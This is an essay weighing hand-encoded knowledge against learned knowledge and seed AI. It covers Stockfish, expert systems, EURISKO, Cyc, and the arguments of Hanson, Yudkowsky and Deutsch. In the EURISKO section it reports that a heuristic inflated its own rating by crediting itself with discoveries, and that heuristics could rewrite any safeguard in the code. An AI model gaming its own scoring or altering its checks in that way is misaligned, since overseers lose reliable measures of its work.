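# Whether AI must be understood before it can be built, and whether a seed AI could do without hand-written knowledge

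## What the dispute is about

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what its builders need to know. The machine at issue is one comparable to a human being, able to do well at medicine, chess, office accounting and most other mental work. Each of those fields requires domain knowledge, which is what one must know to do well in it. A doctor knows which symptoms go together, and an accountant knows which expenses a tax office will question. The disagreement is over how such knowledge gets into a machine and who does the work.

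One side holds that people must hand-encode an AI's knowledge. Designers must first understand a field themselves and then write that understanding into the program as facts, rules or special-purpose code. A system comparable to a human needs knowledge of a great many fields, so the job is slow and expensive, and encoding medicine does little to shorten the work on accounting.

The other side holds that people need to write only a small starting program, a seed AI, that can improve its own design and learn subjects such as medicine and accounting without people supplying each piece of knowledge. Each improvement would help produce the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

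A rough sum shows where the two sides part. Let $A$ be the human work that goes into the general design of the system, and let $d_i$ be the human work of supplying the knowledge for domain $i$. The total for $n$ domains is

$$H = A + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n$$

Believers in hand-encoding expect the $d$ terms to make up most of the total and to stay large. Believers in a seed expect them to shrink to almost nothing once the work in $A$ is done, though they differ on how big $A$ is. The $d$ terms could also fall gradually, if learning one domain made the next one easier. The sum counts only human work, so it leaves out the computing a machine uses to learn what nobody wrote down, which may be enormous.

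The best-known version of this dispute took place in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. They mainly argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very fast, or "foom", but they kept returning to the role of knowledge. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty", and he put more weight on the insights than Hanson did. Hanson thought that "AI just won't happen without a whole lot of content."

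### One chess program, two scoring rules

Chess is a convenient example because the builders of one program, Stockfish, have tried both approaches. Stockfish is free and plays better than any human. It picks a move by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then working backwards on the assumption that each player will choose their best move. The method, alpha-beta search, saves time by skipping lines that cannot change the choice. Even so, the search can seldom reach the end of the game, so the program needs a rule for scoring unfinished positions. By convention, zero means an even position and a positive score favours White.

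For most of Stockfish's history, people wrote its rule for scoring positions. *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, a chess.com explainer, lists the usual ingredients of such rules as material, king safety and pawn structure. In a much simplified example, White has won a knight, which players usually count as three pawns, has given up one pawn for it, and has an exposed king, for which the programmers deduct half a pawn. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +1.5. Somebody who knew chess decided that exposed kings should count. But Stockfish's developers tuned the rule, including the size of such deductions, with fishtest, a system that plays versions of the program against each other, so even the hand-written rule did not come purely from human judgement.

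In August 2020 the developers added an alternative. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a neural network (roughly, a large formula built from many simple steps) that takes basic facts about the position and returns a score. The developers trained it on millions of positions, each paired with the score from a search of moderate depth, and gave it no rule for how much an exposed king should lower the score. The search method did not have to change, and for a time users could choose either scoring rule. Stockfish 12 made the network the default, and the developers credited it, with some associated tuning, for a jump in playing strength. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written rule.

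However, the network learned its rule from the scores of a program that could already judge positions. The program searched to a moderate depth, and such a search needs some way to score the positions where it stops.

### Architecture and content

In a post of 7 December 2008, Hanson defined the "content" of a system as its "small modular features" and its "architecture" as its "most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if a programmer can change it without changing the rest. In the old Stockfish, the half-pawn deduction would be content, since a programmer could double or delete it and the program would still run. The arrangement in which a search feeds positions to a scoring rule is architecture, because almost everything else in the program depends on it. More loosely, architecture is the general design, which stays the same whatever knowledge the system contains.

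Learning programs, like hand-written ones, contain knowledge as well as an architecture. The network that replaced the old rule is full of chess knowledge, but it learned that knowledge in training, whereas programmers wrote the old rule by hand.

Hanson also meant more by content than facts. Replying to Yudkowsky in the comments, he set aside examples like Paris being the capital of France and said he meant anything in the architecture that helps a system focus its attention well. This wide definition covers everything a system knows or is primed to notice, including useful abstractions and expectations. A chess program's habit of examining captures first would qualify, although it is not a fact about chess. Hanson thought human babies inherit plenty of such content, as expectations about which patterns to look for. Yudkowsky agreed that a new AI would need some too, but thought it would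 need substantially less than a baby has.

Some features are hard to classify as architecture or content. Stockfish 18 gave the network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. These inputs in effect direct the network to threats, without specifying what a threatened knight is worth. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, removed some of them as redundant and added new ones describing pairs of pawns. The release notes list these changes under "network architecture" because AI engineers use "architecture" to mean the layout of a particular network. The changes would count as content under Hanson's remark about focusing attention.

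Choices like these give a network its inductive bias, meaning whatever in a learner's design leads it to generalise from its data in some ways rather than others. Every learner has some inductive bias. Two networks that fit the same million positions equally well can still give different outputs for the next one, and no one can tell from the data alone which is right.

### How a program learns its own rule

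The numbers inside a neural network are its weights, and they hold what it has learned. Training sets them. Suppose the network gives a position the score $s$ when the training data give it $t$. The error is $E = (s - t)^2$, and the training procedure nudges each weight $w$ in the direction that makes the error smaller:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. After enough steps on enough positions, the network also gives sensible scores to positions outside its training data. Stockfish 12's program file included the network's weights, much as earlier versions included hand-written rules.

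The language models behind today's chatbots learn in the same general way, but from text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text piece by piece. The text contains the right answers, so no one has to label the examples. The chess equivalent would be a network that learns to predict the next move in millions of recorded games. Human knowledge enters such a network because people played the games, but nobody wrote that knowledge down for the network. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other over whether this counts as people "supplying" the knowledge.

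In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns from trial and reward instead of examples. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess this way through self-play, or playing against itself. It had the rules but no human games to study. Training made the program more likely to choose moves that tended to lead to wins, and its opponent improved at the same rate.

Reinforcement learning needs a training environment, a simulated task with a way of scoring attempts. For chess, that means a board, the rules, an opponent and a result at the end. The scoring often relies on a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is right. Chess has an excellent one, because a short piece of code can recognise checkmate. Programmers have test suites, and mathematicians have software that checks proofs line by line. It is much less obvious what could verify a medical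 diagnosis or a piece of business advice. Someone also has to build the environments, and the cost of building them has become part of the dispute.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

People have used the statement that AI must be understood before it can be built to make at least three different claims.

Understanding the principles of intelligence means knowing, in general, how a system can learn, reason and plan. For the chess program, this would include knowing why searching ahead improves play and why adjusting weights on old positions produces good scores on new ones.

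Understanding the domain means knowing chess. The two are easy to confuse because human experts have the second without the first. One of Yudkowsky's examples in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky is a programmer whom someone asks to write a chess program. The programmer draws on what they know about chess, search and programming, and they do it all with brain circuitry whose workings are opaque to them. Intelligence is something they use without being able to explain it. (A seed AI would differ from this programmer in being able to work on its own circuitry.)

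Understanding the finished system's internals means knowing what the network is doing when it scores a position. This takes almost no extra work with a hand-written rule, since anyone who wonders why the program gave a move a low score can look up the deduction. A learned rule requires separate research, called interpretability.

AlphaZero's builders did not have to explain good chess to it, and they did not know in advance what its network would come to represent. Years later, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether concepts that human players use could be read off the network's internal activity. It used probing, which fits a simple formula to predict a concept, such as whether a king is safe, from the numbers passing through the network. The predictions were accurate for many concepts, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts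 became predictable at about the stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

Later work looked for chess knowledge that people did not have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them, to test whether the players could understand and apply the ideas. This reversed the usual order, because the experts were learning about their own field from the machine.

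So AlphaZero's builders needed little of the domain knowledge and none of the knowledge of internals, but they did need some grasp of how search and learning work. The parties disagree about whether that kind of grasp is enough to build a machine comparable to a human. Domain understanding, the $d$ terms in the sum above, must be acquired again for each new field. An account of intelligence would be part of $A$ and would have to be developed only once, though nobody knows how much work that would take. Knowledge of the internals can wait until the system exists, and it matters more for deciding whether to trust the system than for building it.

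### Four positions

Two questions are enough to separate the main views. The table lists the answers that each view's holders would probably give.

| Position | Must designers understand intelligence? | Must people supply the domain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the knowledge in | Not deeply; a workable architecture will do | Yes, by hand, until the system knows enough to learn for itself |
| Understand intelligence first | Yes | Mostly not, once the principles are clear |
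| Let general learning find it | No; a general learning method will do, given enough data and computing | Not as written rules; the system extracts it from data and trial |
| Build a seed | Enough to write a program that can improve its own design | No; the seed acquires it |

The best-known attempt to write knowledge in by hand is Cyc, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense. Its supporters also expected the machine to take over its own education eventually, so they disagree with the other camps partly about how much a system has to know before that can happen. General learning and the seed have similar entries in the right-hand column, but with general learning, people go on designing the learner and running the training, whereas a seed would progressively take over both. Not everyone fits in one row. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 both for understanding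 intelligence first and for the power of a self-improving program. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, but he argued more broadly that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans already know, and he could imagine other ways of passing it on, such as copying human brains into software.

The same choice can come up inside a single domain. Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares ways to build an AI that gives wise advice. One option is to work out what wisdom is and build a system on those principles. Leong suspects that a team would never get close to finishing this, even in fifty years, and suggests that the most promising version would seek only enough of the principles to build a seed AI that could then make itself wiser. Leong rates the standard method of training on human demonstrations and feedback "very feasible", but worries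 that wisdom is very hard to evaluate. In what Leong admits are "essentially hot-takes", the essay favors training models to imitate particular people whom the builders consider wise. This would take the knowledge from humans without anyone having to spell it out.

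## The case that people must write the knowledge in

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing worked out roughly how long it would take to program a mind by hand. The target was a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, half of Turing's figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so the whole job comes to

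$$\frac{10^9 \text{ digits}}{10^3 \text{ digits per day}} = 10^6 \text{ days of work}$$

Turing estimated that sixty workers could do this in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket." That is 3,000 person-years, with everyone working about 333 days a year. At a more usual 250 days, sixty people would need about 67 years. The estimate also assumes that the workers already know what to write. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. Lenat later chose the slow method deliberately, after seeing other people succeed with programs for narrow fields and finding the limits of a program Lenat had designed to discover things for itself.

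### Expert systems and the bottleneck

The programs for narrow fields were expert systems, which do a specialist's job by applying rules that their builders collected from specialists. In a medical system, a rule might say that if a bacterium is Gram-positive (it holds a certain violet stain), is round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selects the rules that apply and links their conclusions. In Mycin, the medical program that became the model for many others, the inference engine simply started from a possible conclusion and searched for rules that supported it, then for rules that supported those rules' conditions, and so on.

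Lenat and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum concluded from such programs that a program performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", and only secondarily because of clever reasoning (*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, 1987). Their best example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and colleagues built to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allows about 42.9 million structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million, and rules of thumb for reading mass spectra cut it to 1.28 million. First principles of chemistry cut it only to 1.07 million. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another kind of measurement, left one structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that the alternative to talking to some chemists in 1965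 was to wait until 1995 or so for a computer with 43 million processors. The example favours their argument, but it shows that specialists' practical rules narrowed the search far more than general theory did.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that as many again would take a program most of the way to expertise. But experts do not have the rules ready to hand over. The builders interview an expert and write down what they can. When the program makes a mistake, the expert explains what it should have done, and the builders add a rule. Feigenbaum called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Two researchers spent two years learning molecular biology before they built a program called Molgen. The computer company DEC had been using a system called R1 since 1981, and was still extending it when Lenat and Feigenbaum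 wrote.

A finished system also did not help much with the next one. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe a program that schedules machines on a factory floor. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would see that it can still take large parts but not small ones, which might fall through. The program could not adapt, because its builders had recorded only what scheduling normally requires. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might similarly diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Connecting hundreds of such systems did not produce a broader one either, since the builders of each had made their own simplifications. In the sum from the previous section, each $d_i$ was manageable, but finishing one system did not reduce the terms for the others.

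Experts don't mention the knowledge that could have joined these systems, such as the fact that water flows downhill or that people live for a single stretch of time. Lenat and Feigenbaum called it consensus reality and proposed writing it down once, for use in every domain.

### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Lenat had already tried to get a program to find knowledge for itself. AM, finished in 1976, began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. It made new concepts by altering the short pieces of code that defined old ones. For example, swapping "set" for "list" in the definition of a set of sets produces a related but broader concept. AM rediscovered much of elementary mathematics, but then its discoveries tailed off. In Lenat's view, it had reached new areas but could not find heuristics suited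 to them.

EURISKO was meant to fix this. According to *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), the program stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so heuristics could work on heuristics. It ran in three nested loops, picking a topic, such as number theory or games, then a task from that topic's list, then the heuristics that seemed relevant to the task. After each task it recorded what had worked and adjusted its ratings.

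EURISKO once altered a heuristic labelled H12 because it had a good record and, under another heuristic, anything with a good record was worth generalising. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant, which joined several conditions with AND, and EURISKO changed the AND to OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but passed the full test no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including a rule never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only part of the time and tracked the results. It kept the AND rule and a variant of one other.

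Sometimes the process went wrong in ways Lenat had not foreseen. He eventually found that a heuristic called H59 had climbed almost to the maximum rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Heuristics could reach all of the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the code beyond their control. He had also hoped EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its own loops, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs."

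EURISKO's best-known success was at Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules. The program varied fleet designs, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 with a very different fleet after the organisers changed the rules.

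Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO needed a lot of steering. It used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, and every morning he went through the night's results, deleting heuristics that looked invalid and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory.

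Lenat drew different lessons from this work over time. In the 1983 paper, he mostly blamed notation. Early heuristics could run to more than a page of code, and a random change to that much code usually breaks it. When Lenat split them into many small labelled parts, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3, the changes began to produce useful rules. By 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum were instead saying that AM and EURISKO probably had enough methods but had started with too little knowledge, like a campfire too small and too far from the trees to spread. A program that knows little learns slowly because it has no good way to tell which of its new generalisations are worth keeping.

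EURISKO gives only modest support to the second lesson, the one that led to Cyc. Lenat credited a change in notation, not added knowledge, with getting the program to work. At Traveller, ignorance even helped. Lenat thought that other players were carrying over rules from real life, while EURISKO, having no common sense, had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. But Traveller is an artificial world that its rulebooks describe completely, so a program could do well there without knowing about anything else, which is not true of medicine.

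### Cyc and the plan to stop writing

Lenat began Cyc in 1984. An entry in its own language looks like this:

`(genls Tree-ThePlant Plant)`

The word "genls" means that the first collection is a subset of the second, so the line means that all trees are plants. If someone adds that a particular oak is a tree, Cyc's inference engine can conclude that it is a plant and apply whatever other facts and rules Cyc has about plants.

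To find out what needed saying, the team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking mainly for what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. For example, a reader who learns that people burn coke (a fuel made from coal) to turn ore into metal can infer that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore. The team would write that down, then add the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are usually worth more than what goes into them.

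Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect people to do this forever. They planned for a first stage of slow hand-coding, a second in which the system would learn mainly by reading and talking with people, and a third in which it would do research of its own, having used up what humans already knew. Their reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Suppose people add knowledge at a roughly constant rate $h$, while a system that already has an amount of knowledge $K$ can add to it by reading at a rate $r(K)$, which rises as $K$ rises. At first $r(K)$ is close to zero. The point at which reading becomes the better method is $K^*$, where

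$$r(K^*) = h$$

Beyond $K^*$, the system acquires most of its new knowledge by itself. Cyc was therefore a kind of seed, and Lenat and Feigenbaum used that word for the knowledge base they would have to "hand-craft". They differed from believers in a seed AI over what the seed should contain. Theirs would hold a large amount of knowledge and use it to learn more, without needing to be good at redesigning itself.

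The plan then depends on how big $K^*$ is. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at under a million frames, a frame being a record of one concept and its properties. One estimate came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Another came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supposed that a person stores about four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, or 800,000 over roughly 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought writing the frames would take about a decade, and that another decade of reading might bring the system to human breadth and depth. They called the evidence for this timetable only "suggestive", and admitted that they were betting their careers on the ideas behind it.

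The table compares their forecast with two later counts. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports on the first eleven years, and *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an essay that Liu calls an obituary, gives totals for the first forty.

| | Lenat and Feigenbaum's forecast, 1987 | Lenat's report, 1995 | Liu's totals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge written | under 1 million frames | about 1 million statements | about 30 million rules |
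| Work | 200 person-years | 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | 50 million dollars | not stated | 200 million dollars |
| Time | about 10 years | 11 years | 40 years |

The units differ because one frame can hold many statements, but the labour is comparable. Cyc took ten times the predicted work, or about 2,000 person-years, which is two-thirds of Turing's estimate of 3,000.

The counts also allow a rough test of whether Cyc ever began to add to its own knowledge. Up to 1995, the team wrote about 10,000 statements per person-year. After that, the totals imply about 29 million more in 1,900 person-years, or some 15,000 per person-year. These figures are crude, because later staff also worked for customers and the two counts may not cover the same things. But if Cyc had passed $K^*$, the rate should have risen by far more than 50% over thirty years.

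Part of the extra work came from exceptions. The blog post *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach on the statement that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost one, so the rule needs a qualification, and the qualifications multiply. In WIRED's interview *CYC-O*, Lenat explained why the estimate of how many rules common sense requires had gone from 1 million to 2 million to 4 million. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," Lenat said, adding that another 20 to 40 million things would have to go in over the next decade.

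Cyc found paying customers, and the company behind it survived. However, Liu found that its known commercial uses were ordinary, such as combining databases and retrieving information, and saw no sign that its common-sense knowledge gave it an advantage over competitors.

### Hanson's argument from content

Hanson defended Cyc in 2008, when it was already well behind schedule, in a post called "I Heart CYC", which is reprinted in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built and said that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. Hanson argued that anyone who admires EURISKO that much should take seriously what Lenat learned from building it. If AIs learn slowly because they know so little, then they need knowledge more than they need a better architecture, and researchers who start every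 project from scratch keep throwing that knowledge away.

Hanson knew the complaints about Cyc, including those about its logic-like language, its reliance on encyclopedia articles and its secrecy. They did not seem decisive to him, since any project of that size would provoke such disputes. Even if another architecture turned out to be better, he thought, its builders would presumably want to translate Cyc's contents into their own format, because no other source came close in size and integration.

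Another post in the volume, "Shared AI Wins", makes the general argument. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and compared minds with cells, ecosystems and developed economies. A cell has an elegant general plan, but it also has thousands of specialized proteins that nobody could work out from the plan. A country that copied only the legal framework of a rich economy would lack the firms, skills and suppliers that make the framework useful. On this view, it would be odd if minds were the only complex system that needed nothing more than a good structure.

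The argument becomes stronger on Hanson's wide definition of content. Any body of data contains endless patterns, nearly all of them worthless, and a learner with no sense of which ones matter will spend its time on the wrong ones. Babies get a head start, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had given the example of vision, which reaches the brain already sorted into edges, shapes and motion. Hanson also argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on a few, after which everyone can share improvements. Groups that pool their content should therefore beat those that work alone, which was one of Hanson's reasons for doubting that a single AI would race ahead of the rest.

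All this supports the claim that a capable AI needs a great deal of content. To conclude that people must encode it by hand, one must also assume that a machine cannot extract it from ordinary human writing until it already has a lot of it. Hanson accepted that assumption too, saying in the comments on "I Heart CYC" that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings".

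### How the argument has fared

On that premise Hanson was wrong. Language models learn from huge amounts of miscellaneous text, and the builders of today's leading models did not begin by importing Cyc. In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked several hopes they regarded as wishful, including "If only our neural net were big enough." They also listed sentences that they thought a program could understand only with a huge hand-made store of facts. One example was "The box is in the pen. The ink is in the pen", where the first pen is an enclosure and the second a writing instrument. Language models now handle such sentences routinely.

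Lenat was still doubtful in 2016. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, he granted that learning programs could excel at chess and Go, but said this was very different from holding prolonged conversations that lead people to life-and-death decisions. Programs that learned from text now hold such conversations, though this doesn't show that people should rely on them.

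Defenders of hand-encoding can still say that Cyc never got big enough. Hanson raised this possibility after the live debate in 2011, conceding that Cyc had much content but still did not learn fast. According to Auerbach's article, Lenat thought Cyc would need 100 million assertions before it could reason as a human does. It stopped about 70 million short, so strictly speaking the claim is untested. But at 15,000 rules per person-year, writing the rest would take about 4,700 more person-years, over twice what the project had already used. The threshold has also kept moving. Cyc reached the 20 to 40 million range that Lenat once named, and no take-off followed.

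Hanson's other suggestion in 2011, that Lenat had "sought the wrong content or format", is more plausible, and some admirers of Cyc think along similar lines. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed that an AI needs lots of built-in knowledge of the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Yudkowsky's objection in 2008 was harsher. He argued that replacing all the English names in Cyc with random strings would make it clear that the program contained no knowledge of the real world, because the meaning had been in the reader's head. The tree entry above would become something like "everything in G41 is in G87".

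In a 1993 statement that Hanson quoted with approval, Lenat and a colleague, Guha, dismissed architecture, implementation and representation together as "empty AIR" and said that content was the real bottleneck. But if the format reply is right, and Cyc failed because logical statements are the wrong way to hold common sense, then representation was a bottleneck after all, and the 1983 account of EURISKO, with its emphasis on notation, was the better guide.

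Another possible excuse for Cyc is its secrecy. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the approach, says that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside its own company, possibly because it was a closed system. That would fit Hanson's view that groups that share beat those that do not. Secrecy would explain why few others built on Cyc, but not why Cyc's own team, which had full access, never got it to learn quickly.

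Hanson's broader thesis has held up better than Cyc has. After the 2011 debate, Hanson predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and little from new architecture. Language models do contain vast content, most of which people produced by writing for one another over centuries. These models should have surprised Hanson less than someone who expected a machine to reason its way to common sense from a small amount of data. The belief that people would have to restate all this knowledge for machines was wrong. The $d$ terms in the earlier sum do not include the original writing, because people would have done it anyway.

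Near the end of his life, Lenat made a narrower case with Marcus in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). They argued that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct, and that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine them with explicit, curated knowledge. When Cyc reaches a conclusion, a person can inspect every step and see where each piece of knowledge came from. A language model's weights provide no comparable record. This is an advantage where mistakes do serious harm, but it is a reason to use written knowledge to check a capable machine, whereas the original claim was that nobody could build one without it.

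## The case that intelligence must be understood first

Lenat's remedy for a program that knew too little was to write down more knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the underlying problem was that nobody knew what process produces knowledge. He argued this in a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007), about a world where people can add but don't know how they do it, much as most people can see without knowing how vision works. Their pocket calculators rely on a huge table, entered by experts, of sums of numbers from zero to one hundred, so typing in two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message.

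The numbers from 0 to 100 make 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, and the numbers from 0 to 1,000 make about a million. Someone who knows the rule for addition can add numbers of any length using only the hundred sums of single digits and the instruction to carry. In the earlier sum of human work, the calculator experts add a new $d$ for every range of numbers because they lack one small piece of $A$.

The experts estimate that matching a twelve-year-old is at least a century away, and bystanders suggest shortcuts. One wants to store more sums until real addition appears. Another wants a machine that can read, so that it can collect sums from the Web. Others propose evolving a calculator, scanning a brain, training a neural network or waiting for faster computers. One of them expects those computers on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning.

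Yudkowsky rejects all these ideas because none of the speakers is trying to find out what addition is. A calculator that downloads "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven" can repeat the sentence but can't work out a sum it has not seen. He argues that people who don't know what the obstacles are will always be able to think of plans that seem to have none, and that "until you know your idea will work, it won't."

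He also gave an example from real AI research. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but less strongly once the owner hears that there has been a small earthquake. Researchers had invented dozens of special logics for reasoning of this kind and kept having to patch them. Probability theory needs no patch. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given night, independently, and the alarm rings if either happens and never otherwise. When it rings, the chance of a burglary is

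$$P(\text{burglary} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.001 - 0.000001} \approx 0.5$$

If the owner then learns of an earthquake, the chance drops back to 0.001, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to organise such calculations for many connected events. Yudkowsky thought this was the kind of insight that makes a confusing problem manageable.

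The parable assumes that intelligence, like addition, has a short rule behind it. If intelligence is more like a large bundle of abilities, the comparison doesn't apply to the proposal to learn from the Web. A list of sums doesn't show how to carry, but ordinary writing contains arguments, explanations and instructions as well as facts. A machine that learns to handle language has therefore already learned a good part of what people mean by intelligence.

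### Five ways round the problem

A year later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky listed five real proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence:

- Buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as a human brain, and run the best available neural network on it.
- Wait for intelligence to emerge from the Internet once it is big enough.
- Enter a vast number of common-sense facts, as Cyc's team was doing.
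- Scan a human brain in detail and duplicate its parts.
- Evolve an AI, using a really huge amount of computing power.

He conceded that brain scanning and evolution would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He did not concede this about neural networks, the approach of the five closest to how companies later built language models.

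Yudkowsky's complaint was partly about how AI researchers thought. He compared them to alchemists, who memorised things to do with acid and found it hard to make gold, but did not think they needed to discover atoms. Supporters of neural networks had spent years listing the failings of logic-based AI. In his view, they could never ask the most damaging question, how logical deductions were supposed to add up to intelligence, because they could not answer the same question about their own networks.

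Yudkowsky did approve of some learning programs. When a commenter objected that serious researchers had moved on to statistical learning, he agreed that much of the field had improved. He liked the newer methods because their users could often say "what kind of regularity the algorithm assumes and exploits". That means knowing the algorithm's inductive bias, which is much less than having a theory of intelligence.

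### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thought the missing insight was philosophical. He argued this in *Creative Blocks*, an Aeon essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shorter form. Deutsch had no doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is possible. The laws of physics imply that a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and a brain is a physical object. But he thought there had been no progress towards AGI in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 could program one any better than Turing could have.

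Deutsch thought that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing, criticising the guesses and throwing out the ones that fail, rather than by extracting theories from observations. Deutsch thought that picturing an AGI as a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas relied on a false theory of knowledge, and he compared this to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Once people had the right theory, he thought, one more idea might be enough to build an AGI, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

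The LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes more of the argument from the full essay. Programmers normally start by describing the output they want, but nobody can describe the right explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from the motion of galaxies, before finding it. Deutsch thought that evolving a program would not help, because whatever judged the candidates would itself need general intelligence. He also denied that learning from repetition could be enough. For example, he had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and was not surprised when one began with 20.

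Commenters found weak points in most of these steps. One pointed out that a program could propose explanations of dark matter and check them against existing measurements, without anyone knowing the answer in advance. Another replied that trying every possible explanation would take impossibly long. That is fair, but if so, Deutsch's problem becomes one of efficient search, which engineers might solve. The calendar example is also weaker than it looks, because "years begin with 19" is not the best generalisation from the data. A learner shown every year from 1900 to 1999 could notice that when a digit goes from 9 to 0, the digit to its left goes up by one, and so expect 2000.

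Language models have weakened Deutsch's case more than these objections did. Their builders trained them to predict text and earn rewards, roughly the approach he had called futile, without first settling any question in the theory of knowledge. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers, two of them philosophers, argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that some machines are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

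Deutsch has a stricter standard. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mostly about choosing motivations, and that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. But he would be convinced by one case that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put to him, in which a future model solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. This standard concerns only what the model does, so a trained model could meet it before any philosopher had made the advance that Deutsch called a prerequisite.

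### Building without an explanation

The human brain is the oldest counterexample to the view that intelligence must be understood before it can be built. Evolution produced it by preserving helpful variations, without a designer who knew how thinking works. Yudkowsky now uses this argument himself. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An entry in its online supplement, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI...*, says that understanding may help but concludes that the idea that people need it to produce intelligence "doesn't hold water".

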